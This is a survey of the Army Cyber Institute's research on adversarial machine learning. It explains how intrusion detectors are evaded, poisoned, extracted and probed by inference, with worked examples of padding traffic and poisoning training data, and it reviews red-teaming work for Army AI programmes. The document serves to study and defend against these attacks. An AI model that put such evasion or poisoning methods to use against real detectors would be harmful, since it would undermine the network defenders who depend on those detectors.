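# Army Cyber Institute research on AI security, adversarial machine learning and military AI

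## The institute, its researchers and the four ways to attack a machine learning model

The Army Cyber Institute is a research centre at the United States Military Academy at West Point, New York, where the US Army educates many of its future officers. Since about 2019 some of its staff have worked on artificial intelligence, particularly on how machine learning systems can be attacked. An attacker can often make such a system fail by altering its input or the data it learned from. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. It matters to the Army, which wants machine learning to help defend its networks and recognise targets. Institute researchers have tried to fool intrusion detectors in experiments, advised Army programmes on how to test AI, and argued over how much a military system should decide without a person.

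### Origins, funding and laboratories

The institute grew out of West Point's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, whose staff spent the 2000s pressing for a separate Army career in cyber operations. According to *Army Cyber Corps* (Anderson, 2025), a history by the cyber branch's historian, Secretary of the Army John McHugh ordered the creation of a cyber centre at the academy in October 2012. *SecArmy officially opens Cyber Institute at West Point* (Bunkley, 2014) reports that the institute formally opened with a ribbon cutting on 3 October 2014, with Colonel Gregory Conti as director. Sources therefore differ on whether the institute was founded in 2012 or 2014. *Why cyber?* (Beum, 2020), written from inside the institute, gives 2012.

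Beum said West Point was chosen for its depth of academic experience and its influence on future leaders. The institute then supplied instructors to nine academic departments. Its researchers were to look five to ten years ahead, which the commands running daily operations have little time to do. The Army Cyber Institute describes itself as a mix of "academic think tank and operational laboratory", and its research questions include how adversaries can manipulate AI and how to protect against that.

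According to *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, an article from the military communications and electronics association AFCEA, the institute supports US Cyber Command, which directs the armed forces' cyber operations; Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of that effort; the Army Cyber Center of Excellence, which handles training; and West Point itself. Most of the institute's money comes from other organisations, which AFCEA lists as Army laboratories and development centres, the National Security Agency, the Office of Naval Research, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and two agencies that fund speculative research, DARPA for defence and IARPA for intelligence.

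West Point announced that an institute team would receive $1 million of a larger DARPA award for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. It also reported $525,000 from the research and engineering office for software to assist cyber operators, in a project with Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories, Virginia Tech and the company Peraton Labs. When research is funded this way, the sponsor's needs probably shape the choice of topic, and the partners may contribute as much to a finished tool as the institute does.

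AFCEA lists four laboratories at the institute. The Cyber Modeling and Simulation Research Lab runs CyberVAN, a replica network on which researchers can generate traffic and test tools without touching a live system. The Intelligent Cyber-Systems and Analytics Research Lab builds autonomous cyber systems and decision-support software. The Internet of Things Research Lab studies communication between internet-enabled devices. The Cognitive Security Research Lab works on protecting human decision-making from manipulation through social and online channels. The analytics lab handles most of the work on attacks against machine learning. In a 2025 advertisement, the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory sought a postdoctoral researcher to support that lab and the Internet of Things lab, with duties that included generating deceptive inputs for intrusion detectors.

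The institute remains active. Minton's *Army Principal Cyber Advisor engages cadets and faculty during West Point visit* (2025) names Robert Barnsby as director and quotes him on its work in AI, electronic warfare, quantum computing and critical infrastructure security. West Point's official *Army Cyber Institute* page, from April 2026, still lists it in the department where it began. The U.S. Army's *Secretary of the Army’s Cyber Strategic Seminar examines cyber policy* (2026) reports that each seminar member would write a research paper in partnership with the institute.

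Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett now leads the institute's AI research. His official West Point profile, *Matthew Corbett*, as of August 2026, lists his subjects as decision support, AI for cybersecurity, and human-machine teaming, all of which concern using AI. An earlier group of authors, several of whom have since left, wrote most of the institute's research on attacking it.

### The researchers

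Nathaniel Bastian is the central figure in that group. He flew medical evacuation helicopters before he turned to operations research, the mathematics of planning and decisions. At the institute he served as chief data scientist, head of the Data and Decision Sciences division and chief scientist, according to his official biography, West Point's *LTC Nathaniel D. Bastian*. He also directed the analytics lab, according to an older profile, CSIAC's *MAJ Nathaniel D. Bastian, PhD*. Between his posts at the institute, he was chief AI architect at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists him under both organisations. The paper set out the plans of a working group on adversarial AI across the military and the intelligence agencies.

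Elie Alhajjar, a mathematician, came to West Point from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. He was a senior research scientist at the institute and an associate professor in the academy's mathematics department, according to JAPCC's *Dr Elie Alhajjar*. He has since moved to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Paul Maxwell spent 24 years as an Army armour officer and then became the institute's cyber fellow of computer engineering, according to Small Wars Journal's *Paul Maxwell*. The institute's intrusion detection experiments began with *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), which the two wrote with Bastian.

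*Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022), an essay for officers, applies the same ideas to target recognition. Maxwell was deputy director by then, and his co-authors were both captains at the institute. David Bierbrauer, a signal officer with a master's degree in applied mathematics and statistics, worked there as a data engineer and data scientist. Nick Starck, a cyber officer, studied information warfare and data privacy.

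Bastian's later career makes it harder to say what counts as the institute's work. He has been a programme manager at DARPA since 2023, alongside his academy post. AFCEA still introduced him as an institute division chief, and a July 2025 postdoctoral advertisement named him as the adviser for a position there. In the same year he founded a separate group, the Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence Research & Engineering (LAIRE), within West Point's Robotics Research Center, where he is now deputy director. His biography puts his institute roles in the past, but other pages, such as CSIAC's *Nathaniel D. Bastian, PhD*, place him at both the institute and DARPA. The institute and the robotics centre are also in the same department, which makes their work harder to separate.

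LAIRE's subjects also overlap with Bastian's earlier ones. Its page, West Point's *Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence Research & Engineering (LAIRE)*, lists AI security and robustness as a research area, and its recent publications include LeakAgent, a 2025 system that attacks language models to make them leak private information. A reader who knows Bastian from the 2020 experiments could easily credit such a paper to the institute. A workable rule is to count research as the institute's if its authors were on the staff when they wrote it, and to label later work by former staff as such. For papers from 2025, the year of the changeover, the affiliation printed on the paper is the best guide.

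None of this writing is Army policy. Shipp and colleagues state that their views "do not reflect the official policy or position" of the Army, the Defense Department or the US government, and Starck and colleagues include a similar notice in their essay. So when an institute author recommends that a person stay in control of a weapon, this is evidence of that officer's or scientist's view, not the Army's.

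### How a detector learns

The institute's early experiments concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A network intrusion detection system, for example, watches network traffic and flags what looks like an attack. Traditionally, analysts wrote the rules for such systems by hand. Alhajjar and colleagues note that hand-written rules often miss new kinds of intrusion, which is one reason to use machine learning, where the system learns its rules from examples.

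Each example is a record of one connection. It consists of a list of measurements, called features and written x, and a label y, which is 0 for benign traffic and 1 for malicious. Training searches a family of possible rules for the rule f that makes the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Alhajjar and colleagues reverse the two values, evidently by mistake, since training would then reward wrong labels. This loss is hard to minimise directly, so practitioners often use a smoother function, such as the logistic loss, instead.

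Take an invented detector with just two features: the number of failed logins in a connection, and the kilobytes that the sender transmits. In the training records, attackers guessing passwords fail often and send little, while ordinary users fail rarely and send more. Suppose that training produces this rule:

score = 2 × failed logins − 0.5 × kilobytes

The detector raises an alarm whenever the score is above zero. A password-guessing connection with four failed logins and 6 kilobytes of data scores 8 − 3 = 5, which raises the alarm. Real detectors use dozens or hundreds of features and much more complex rules, but the same four attacks apply to them.

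### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference

Alhajjar and colleagues take these four categories from NIST. Starck and colleagues also use them, but call extraction "reverse engineering", and specify the access each type of attack requires.

| Attack | When it happens | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training, while the model is in use | Control over the model's inputs | Wrong answers on chosen inputs |
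| Poisoning | Before or during training | Control over some of the training data | A model with a flaw built in |
| Extraction | After training | The ability to send inputs and observe outputs, or possession of a device that holds the model | A copy of the model, or a close imitation |
| Inference | After training | The ability to send inputs and observe outputs | Knowledge of the data used in training |

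The password guesser evades the invented detector by padding the connection with 14 kilobytes of meaningless data. This raises the total to 20 kilobytes and lowers the score to 8 − 10 = −2, so no alarm sounds, even though the guesses are unchanged. The padded connection is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gives the wrong answer. Shipp and colleagues also describe using adversarial examples to cause false alarms until the model's users can no longer get valid answers from it, or to provoke a particular reaction from a larger system that depends on the model.

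Poisoning takes longer. For weeks before the next round of training, the attacker opens harmless connections and mistypes a password several times in each. An analyst correctly labels them benign. The new model learns that failed logins mean little, and their weight in the score falls from 2 to, say, 0.5. The original attack now scores 2 − 3 = −1 and passes without any padding. The current edition of the government taxonomy, NIST (2025), calls this variant clean-label poisoning because the attacker has no control over the labels. NIST also recognises model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the model's internal parameters instead of its data. Detectors that keep learning from live traffic are vulnerable to what Shipp and colleagues call the "boiling frog" attack. The intruder makes the traffic gradually stranger, in steps too small to cause an alarm, until the detector treats the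 intrusion as normal.

An attacker can extract a rule this simple with only a few probes. Keeping failed logins at four, the attacker sends more and more data and finds that the alarms stop at 16 kilobytes. With two failed logins, they stop at 8. The detector evidently raises an alarm when there are less than 4 kilobytes of data per failed login, and the attacker has learned this without seeing any code. Encrypting the model would not have helped, and Starck and colleagues say the same about this class of attack in general. The hard part on a real network is observing the outputs, since an intruder may have to guess from a dropped connection whether an alarm went off. An attacker can also capture the equipment that runs a model. In the AFCEA article, Bastian gives the example of an enemy shooting down a drone and taking it apart to study the model on board.

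An inference attack tries to reveal information about a model's training data. The most familiar form is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in that data. In the method Starck and colleagues describe, the attacker collects inputs and outputs from the target model and uses them to train a second model, which predicts whether the target was trained on a given record. This can work because models often produce higher-confidence outputs for records they were trained on. The two-feature detector is too simple to retain information about a single connection, but a large model may do so. If the attack shows that the training data includes a record of the attacker's own secret break-in, the attacker learns that the defenders discovered it.

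The four categories cover what NIST calls predictive AI, systems that label or forecast. NIST's 2025 edition adds others for generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots. These notably include prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted text to make a model depart from its instructions.

### What the attacker knows

Each of these attacks is easier for someone who knows the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. An attacker who knew the weights of the invented detector could calculate the 16-kilobyte threshold from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box. It considers black-box attacks the most practical and justifies studying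 white-box attacks as a way to test against the worst case. A high success rate in a white-box experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well an outsider would do.

Transferability narrows that gap, because an adversarial example made against one model will often fool another. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the results against the real target. Suppose a second detector, trained on different traffic, requires 4.5 kilobytes per failed login instead of 4. The connection padded to 20 kilobytes gets past both detectors, while one padded to exactly 16 gets past only the first. Larger changes tend to transfer better in this example, and on a network they have little downside for the attacker, because the traffic doesn't have to look natural to a person.

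The effect is well established outside the Army. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples largely carried over between models, whether they were trained with the same technique or different ones, and describes black-box attacks that used this against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The effect also complicates the institute's own use of the term "white-box". Alhajjar and colleagues say that they "model a white-box attack" by trying their examples on eleven classifiers, but only four of these belonged to the combined model that guided two of their main search methods, so the tests on the other seven were tests of transferability.

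## Experiments on evading network intrusion detectors, 2019 to 2026

An early institute experiment tested the poisoning of malware classifiers' training data rather than the evasion of network intrusion detectors. Devine and Bastian (2019), in *Intelligent Systems Design for Malware Classification Under Adversarial Conditions*, trained ten standard classifiers to sort 12,536 malware samples into types such as viruses, worms and adware. They trained each classifier three times: on clean data, on data with a fifth of every sample's features altered, and on data with random labels on a fifth of the samples. The altered features did little harm to most classifiers, but the random labels did more, cutting the accuracy of a single decision tree from 89.2% to 80.0%.

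As a defence, Devine and Bastian used stacking, in which a further model made the final decision from the outputs of all ten models. The stack scored 92.6% after the feature changes and 91.8% after the label changes, compared with 92.6% and 91.1% for the best single classifiers. Out of roughly 3,100 test samples, the stack classified about one more correctly after the feature changes and about 21 more after the label changes. Devine and Bastian described their random corruption as naive and suggested three more capable methods: genetic algorithms, particle swarms and generative adversarial networks. A year later, Alhajjar and colleagues used all three to evade intrusion detectors.

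### Why traffic is harder to alter than an image

An attacker has less freedom to alter a traffic record than a photograph, where any pixel can change slightly without changing what the picture shows. If the attacker changes the protocol field from TCP to UDP, two incompatible ways of sending data, the connection fails and so does the attack. Alhajjar and colleagues therefore used their knowledge of networks to separate the features an attacker could change from those that had to stay fixed.

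They used two public data sets. UNSW-NB15, from the Australian Centre for Cyber Security, has 49 fields per record, which become 196 numerical features because each possible value of a field such as "protocol" gets its own column. Only 23 of these features could be changed. NSL-KDD, a revision of a data set from 1999, yields about 120 features, of which 29 could be changed.

Even these features could be changed only within limits. A sender can raise the byte count by adding empty packets, but cannot safely lower it without knowing which bytes the attack needs, so most values could only rise. In UNSW-NB15 a few values could also fall, such as the "time to live", a counter that the sender sets in each packet. Some features also depend on each other. For example, the share of connections to the same service and the share to different services must add up to 1. Alhajjar and colleagues did not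 try to keep the changes small, because altered traffic does not have to look natural.

### Four ways of altering a record

Each method started with a malicious record and changed only its modifiable features. The genetic algorithm kept a population of variants, swapped segments between them, made random changes and favoured the variants that a guiding model rated most likely to be benign. Particle swarm optimisation moved a group of variants through the space of possible values, pulling each one towards the best point it had found and the best point found by the group. The generative adversarial network trained two neural networks against each other, one to alter malicious records and the other to recognise the altered records. A Monte Carlo baseline repeatedly made random changes and kept the best result for each record.

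The four classifiers in the guiding model were a support vector machine, a decision tree, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours. Alhajjar and colleagues measured the evasion rate, the share of malicious records that a detector labels as normal. The table gives their averages for all eleven classifiers, then averages for the seven outside the guiding model, calculated from the paper's results for each classifier.

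| Records | UNSW-NB15, all eleven | UNSW-NB15, other seven | NSL-KDD, all eleven | NSL-KDD, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.00% | 2.52% | 36.83% | 35.29% |
| Genetic algorithm | 73.71% | 67.28% | 65.92% | 53.76% |
| Particle swarm | 63.23% | 56.37% | 57.13% | 43.53% |
| Generative network | 49.85% | 56.24% | 66.40% | 65.08% |
| Random changes | 63.17% | 67.73% | 58.31% | 50.60% |

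The UNSW-NB15 test set contains 45,328 malicious records. At the average rates, a detector misses about 2,270 of them when they are unaltered and about 33,400 after the genetic algorithm changes them.

Random changes did about as well as the particle swarm on both data sets across all eleven classifiers. On UNSW-NB15, they also matched the genetic algorithm across the seven classifiers outside the guiding model (67.7% against 67.3%). This suggests that most of the damage on that data set came from the freedom to make large changes to 23 features, and that a sophisticated search added little against a detector the attacker had not modelled. However, the random baseline tried 250 alterations per record and kept the best, so an attacker with a single attempt would probably do worse.

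On NSL-KDD the generative network still clearly outperformed random changes, but that data set has more serious problems. Its attacks date from the 1990s and make up more than half of its records, and Alhajjar and colleagues say that its normal traffic is unlike modern traffic. The detectors missed more than a third of the unaltered malicious records. UNSW-NB15 is newer but dates from 2015. The team did not tune any of the classifiers, so a well-maintained detector might resist evasion better.

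Results varied widely between classifiers. On UNSW-NB15, the genetic algorithm got every malicious record past the decision tree but only a quarter past quadratic discriminant analysis, a statistical method that draws curved boundaries between classes. Some changes made malicious records easier to detect. Gradient boosting, which builds many small trees in sequence, missed 32% of the unaltered malicious records in NSL-KDD but only 1% of those the particle swarm had altered.

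Alhajjar and colleagues recommend against using support vector machines and decision trees in intrusion detectors because these were the easiest to fool. But both were part of the model that guided the attacks, so the genetic algorithm and the swarm had optimised malicious records to evade them. The case against decision trees is stronger because random changes also got more than 90% of malicious records past them on both data sets.

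### From records to packets

Alhajjar and colleagues changed numbers in a table and did not turn the altered records back into traffic. Doing so is difficult because a detector's features summarise a whole connection, and many different sequences of packets, or none, could produce a given summary. Hore, Shah and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Deep PackGen* by altering the packets themselves. Bastian co-wrote the study with researchers at the University of South Florida.

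The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward which actions work. The program could change only packets sent from the attacker to the target, since an attacker does not control the replies. It could, for example, adjust a packet's time to live by one or add meaningless bytes copied from benign traffic. After each change, the software corrected the packet's checksum, a number that receiving equipment uses to detect damaged data. The program earned a reward for each classifier it fooled, out of three.

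When Hore and colleagues tested the program on data from the same source as its training data, it disguised an average of 66.4% of malicious packets across five types of attack and five types of classifier. The average fell to 39.8% on data from another network, against classifiers trained on that network's traffic. The lower figure better indicates what an outsider could achieve.

Both figures are for single packets, but an attack usually needs several. If an attack took ten packets, one flagged packet was enough to raise an alarm, and each packet independently had a 66.4% chance of passing, all ten would get through less than 2% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because real packets from one attack resemble each other, so if one passes, the others are probably more likely to pass too. Hore and colleagues also opened altered packets in Wireshark, a program for inspecting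 traffic, to show that they could still form part of a connection. This is good evidence that the packets were well formed, but weaker evidence that the attack would still work.

### The institute's own data set

The institute could address the age of the public data sets by collecting new data. Nack, McKenzie and Bastian (2024) built a replica home network from physical internet-connected devices, which they describe in *ACI-IoT-2023*. They recorded its wired and wireless traffic over five days, during which they ran scans, floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a device, password guessing and spoofing, where one device impersonates another. They released labelled records of connections, known as flows, and labelled packet captures.

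Others have since used the data. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Tabular IoT Attack 2024* draws on it and other public data sets, and *Toward Real-World IoT Security* (2025) uses it to study how well a detector trained on one network works on traffic from another. That question also matters to the Army, because a home network of smart devices does not represent a military network well.

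### The 2026 robustness study

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of detector on ACI-IoT-2023. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth led the work with West Point funding, and Bastian listed the academy, not the institute, as an affiliation. The detectors used 30 features to sort flows into twelve classes, eleven for types of attack and one for benign traffic. One detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the other two were neural networks, described in the paper as a CNN and an LSTM.

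The simpler of the two attacks is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

altered x = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the model's error. The attack then changes every feature by the same amount, epsilon (the perturbation budget), in the direction that increases the error. The stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes 40 smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one, but keeps every feature within epsilon of its original value.

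| Attack | Epsilon | "CNN" accuracy | LSTM accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.06% | 99.36% | 99.98% |
| One step | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| One step | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| One step | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| 40 steps | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| 40 steps | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| 40 steps | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

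Raj and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on clean data can be misleading, and they recommend CNN-based detectors for networks under attack. The warning about accuracy is sound, but the recommendation is much less well supported. Three models are also too few to establish their broader claim that more accurate detectors are less robust.

One reason is that the attacks ignored the constraints the 2020 study had respected. They altered all 30 features, including the protocol and the port numbers. Against the invented detector that counts failed logins and kilobytes, the one-step attack would add data and reduce the number of failed logins, but a password guesser can do only the first. Raj and colleagues describe their changes as ones an attacker could plausibly make, but concede that the attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". Their figures measure how sensitive each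 model is to small changes in its inputs, not how often an intruder would get through.

Another weakness is that the inputs include an identifier for each flow and the time at which it occurred. In a five-day recording, researchers run each attack at particular times, so a model can score well by learning the schedule. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines this kind of shortcut in another data set. Learning the schedule could also help explain why the forest's performance collapsed. Raj and colleagues measure each feature in standard deviations, so an epsilon of 0.01 means a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the flows were spread evenly over five days, that would shift each timestamp by about 20 minutes, possibly enough to move a flow out of the period that the forest had learned to associate with an attack. A real intruder could not alter these timestamps,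 because they come from the detector's clock.

Raj and colleagues instead blame the way trees divide data. A tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold, so a tiny change can send a record down a different branch, whereas a neural network's output changes more smoothly. Both explanations are plausible, and repeating the test without identifiers and timestamps would help to distinguish between them. Accuracy figures from the team's test with random noise would also help, but they report only that the CNN was the most robust to it. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the forest failed because of the attack or would have failed under any small disturbance, a comparison that the random baseline used in 2020 made possible.

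The forest's scores after the attack are also suspiciously steady. At most settings it scored almost exactly 26.9%, which is what a detector would score by labelling everything benign, since benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set. The forest may have been letting nearly every attack through. The results by category don't fully fit that explanation, because the forest still recognised brute-force attacks better than other kinds.

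The three models also did not all face the same test. A forest has no gradient, so Raj and colleagues attacked it with examples built against the CNN and relied on transferability. Such attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, which makes the forest's collapse more striking, but they cannot show how it would fare against an attack designed for trees.

The labels on the neural networks also need correcting. A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides small filters across neighbouring inputs. The network labelled a CNN in this study has no such filters. It has six fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before, so its results are weak evidence about convolutional networks. An LSTM is designed to remember earlier items in a sequence, but here it received each flow as a sequence of one. The network labelled a CNN was ahead only at the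 smallest budget. At 0.05 and 0.1, the LSTM did slightly better under both attacks.

A similar problem affects the claim that scans are especially easy to disguise. Raj and colleagues support it partly with a score they call CLEVER. The established CLEVER method estimates the smallest change to an input that would make a particular model err, but their version averages the distances between 100 records of the same class. Because this calculation uses neither the model nor the other classes, the score cannot show how close a record is to being misclassified. Their better evidence is F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections. It fell by up to 78% for scans and by only 0.04% for brute-force attacks under similar conditions.

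Raj and colleagues tested no defences. Developers usually start with adversarial training, which adds altered attacks to the training data with their correct labels. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) compares models trained with and without such attacks, using only alterations that respect the constraints of a computer network. Until someone runs a similar comparison on ACI-IoT-2023, the 2026 ranking applies only to undefended models.

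### Why the results for tree-based models differ

The random forest came last in the 2026 study, but in 2020 it was among the more robust classifiers on UNSW-NB15. The genetic algorithm got 31% of malicious records past it, compared with an average of 74%. Both results can be correct, because the 2020 study counted only attacks that passed as normal, while the 2026 study measured accuracy over twelve classes. Labelling a port scan as a ping sweep lowers that accuracy, even though the detector would still raise an alarm.

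The attacks also differed. Alhajjar and colleagues made large changes to a few features, guided by a group of models that included a decision tree, while Raj and colleagues made tiny changes to every feature, guided by a neural network. A forest might withstand the first attack because many of its trees rely on features the attacker cannot change, and fail against the second because small changes to every feature push records across many thresholds at once. Nobody has tested this explanation on a common data set. The label "tree-based" is also too broad, because in the same 2020 test the genetic algorithm got more than 99% of malicious records past the decision tree, gradient boosting and bagging (another method that combines trees).

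### Synthetic traffic

A companion paper, *Synthetic Network Packet Generation through Statistical Learning and Genetic Algorithms* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), compares two ways of generating artificial traffic meant to stay within realistic limits for each class in ACI-IoT-2023. One samples from a statistical summary of the real data, and the other uses a genetic algorithm. Both keep every feature within the range observed for its class and accept an example only if two anomaly detectors, models that learn what is typical of a class, classify it as normal. The statistical method produced 12,000 examples in about 11 seconds, while the genetic algorithm took about 35 minutes.

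Separately trained anomaly detectors accepted nearly all the examples from both methods. This result is least convincing for attacks with few real records, where new data would help most. The real data contains only five records of ARP spoofing, an attack that redirects traffic on a local network. Each method generated 1,000 examples from these five records, and the detectors that checked the examples were trained on the same five.

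The paper counts 879,027 of the 1,231,411 records as benign (71%), while the robustness study counts 329,295 (27%). Neither paper explains the difference. It affects how to interpret the forest's collapse, because a detector that labelled everything benign would be 71% accurate by the first count and 27% accurate by the second.

The "packets" in the title are rows of 75 features that summarise flows, so the method narrows the gap between features and real traffic only slightly. It does rule out values never seen in a class, which the gradient attacks did not. But a range check on each feature would allow a row whose average packet length exceeds its maximum packet length, and the anomaly detectors might not catch it. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked whether the rows correspond to valid protocol behaviour, or whether training on them improves a detector. *Deep PackGen*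 had come closer to real traffic three years earlier by altering actual packets. Researchers could do the same with the packet captures released with ACI-IoT-2023, then recalculate the flow features and check whether the detector still raises an alarm.

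## From attacking models to red teaming Army systems

In 2020, the year of the institute's first intrusion experiments, Bastian helped write a research agenda on the same problem for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. His co-authors came from the National Security Agency, the Army Research Laboratory and the Army's C5ISR Center, which researches communications, cyber and surveillance technology. They all belonged to the Adversarial AI Working Group, which hoped to stop these organisations from duplicating each other's work.

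### The working group's argument

Shipp and colleagues gave the group three topics. "AI Trusted Robustness" covered the overlap between resisting attacks and the wider aims of trustworthy AI, such as fairness and explainable decisions. "AI System Security" covered defending a model and everything around it. "AI/ML Architecture Vulnerabilities" covered how attacks differ between models that learn from labelled examples, from unlabelled data, and by trial and reward.

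Their main argument concerned system security. An attacker can strike at any stage of the pipeline, from data collection and feature selection through training and testing to deployment, but researchers had concentrated on defending the finished model. Damage at an early stage carries through to later ones. The intruder who mistypes passwords for weeks, for example, corrupts the data collection, and encrypting the finished detector can't repair that. Shipp and colleagues therefore wanted developers to track where data and labels come from. They also wanted AI versions of the red team exercises, penetration tests and audits that security staff already run on ordinary software.

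Shipp and colleagues cite both of the institute's early experiments, but neither fully supports the claim it is cited for. They cite the intrusion detection study to support the claim that defences that work on images and spam have limited success on networks. In that study, Alhajjar and colleagues tested attacks, not defences, so their results show only that undefended detectors are easy to fool. Shipp and colleagues cite the malware study to support the claim that poisoning can degrade a model's predictions or redirect them. In that study, Devine and Bastian corrupted their data at random, which showed degradation but not an attacker steering the result.

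Shipp and colleagues also warned that one successful attack is weak evidence of risk. Small changes in training can stop a poisoning attack from working, and some classes are easier to attack than others. They recommended giving every attack the same budget, choosing targets at random and testing whether the results are statistically significant. They noted that even then, a percentage may be the wrong measure in cyber defence, where one rare break-in can be catastrophic.

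Alhajjar made the case to military readers in *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, an undated AFCEA essay from Alhajjar's time at the institute. Alhajjar cited the institute's work on transferability and asked commanders to consider robustness before deploying a model on a critical mission. Adversarial examples might be rare in civilian life, Alhajjar argued, but the military wants to send robots into enemy-controlled areas, where the enemy has the time and ability to prepare such examples.

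### Bastian's method for assessing a system

In *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a lecture given on 17 May for the Defense Department information centre CSIAC, Bastian (2022) explained how to assess a particular system. He first classified attackers by their access to the model. Besides white-box and black-box attackers, he described a "hidden box" attacker, who cannot query the model and must guess how it works from the way the other side behaves. He grouped the attacks into evasion, poisoning and "model inversion", a term he used for both extraction and inference. The assessor then works out which of the nine combinations of access and attack a real adversary could manage.

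Bastian then matched defences to attacks. Some defences are procedures for running the system, and others change the model, its training or its inputs. The table lists a selection.

| Attack | Procedures around the model | Technical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Trace the source of the data; check each new model against a trusted "golden" data set and against earlier models | Remove suspicious records before training |
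| Evasion | Limit repeated queries; prepare a response plan for attacks | Train on altered examples; add a "null" class for inputs that vary more than expected |
| Model inversion | Include randomised responses in the data | Add random noise during computation, so that the model reveals less about its training data |

He also listed gradient hiding, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate which input changes would increase a model's error. Gradient hiding is a weak defence wherever adversarial examples transfer from another model, as they did to the random forest in the 2026 robustness study.

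Bastian's own demonstration used the same kind of transfer. The neural network ResNet50 stood in for a deployed face recognition system, and DenseNet121 stood in for the attacker's imitation of it. The two were trained on separate parts of one collection of face photographs. The attack altered images using the fast gradient sign method on DenseNet121, then submitted them to ResNet50. Across 100,000 pairs of images, Bastian reported a "substantial impact" on performance. He presented this as a test of an attacker with no information about the deployed model, but training on the same collection probably made the two networks more alike than such an attacker could count on.

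One of the lecture's example assessments covers software that helps analysts find attacks on a network. The software collects data, picks out the streams of interest, generates and ranks alerts, and recommends which ones a person should act on. An attacker could add odd but harmless activity to the traffic that defines "normal", hide a later intrusion among similar activity, and learn which actions produce high-ranking alerts. Bastian recommended cleaning the baseline traffic, training on altered attacks and adding noise to protect the data. He also noted that an attacker would struggle to imitate a system that processes its data so heavily, and that commercial products may be hard to assess because their workings are secret.

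The other assessment concerns software that summarises public information for influence operations. An adversary could mislead it by inserting spaces, deleting letters or swapping words. Bastian reported that checks such as spelling correction reduced attacks by 74%, and that training on altered text reduced them by 83%. The slides do not give the original success rate, so it is unclear how many attacks would still work. If 60% had worked before, about one in ten would still work after an 83% reduction.

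For practical testing, Bastian demonstrated the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that then contained 39 attacks and 29 defences. He cautioned that such attacks pose little risk to some AI systems, so an assessor should first learn what the system is for.

### What the institute did for Army programmes

Most of the evidence that this work reached Army programmes comes from Bastian's interview in AFCEA's magazine *SIGNAL*. The article is undated, but it refers to a 100-day AI plan that the Army began in March and a 500-day plan due that summer. Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024) reports that the 100-day plan ran from March to June 2024, so the interview probably dates from that spring, after Bastian had joined DARPA.

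The institute had already helped with "data and AI red teaming" for TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node. TITAN is a mobile ground station that combines data from many sensors to help soldiers find targets. Bastian did not say what the team attacked or what it found.

His team was also starting to advise Project Linchpin, the Army's pipeline for developing AI models and delivering them to its programmes. TITAN was Linchpin's main customer, according to AFCEA's *Army Officials Plan to Reduce Cyber Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The institute was to help with adversarial testing and with a framework for quantifying the security risk from a model's weaknesses. Shipp and colleagues had described quantifying this risk as an unsolved problem four years earlier.

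The advice drew on PROTECT, the Platform for Robustness and Operational Testing to Enhance Cybersecurity Technology, which the institute was developing for the C5ISR Center. A user submits a model and its data, and the platform runs simulated attacks on them and reports the weaknesses it finds. Bastian did not say how many weaknesses PROTECT finds or how many programmes have used it.

Linchpin adopted security measures similar to those the institute was recommending. The U.S. Army's *Project Linchpin* (2024) includes an "AI Layered Defense Framework" in its plans for the year. Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI* reports that the Army asked companies to comment on a first version that July. Bastian tied his team's advice to the same 100-day and 500-day plans, so the institute may well have influenced the framework. But the officials AFCEA and Breaking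 Defense quoted on the plans credited industry and did not mention the institute.

Bastian said his team had a larger role in Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's project to put the information commanders need into one system. The team had been "helping lead the cybersecurity efforts," he said, by advising on the design and developing a framework for red teaming the finished system. He was particularly concerned about the smaller devices that lower-level units carry, because he saw more risk of an enemy manipulating the system there.

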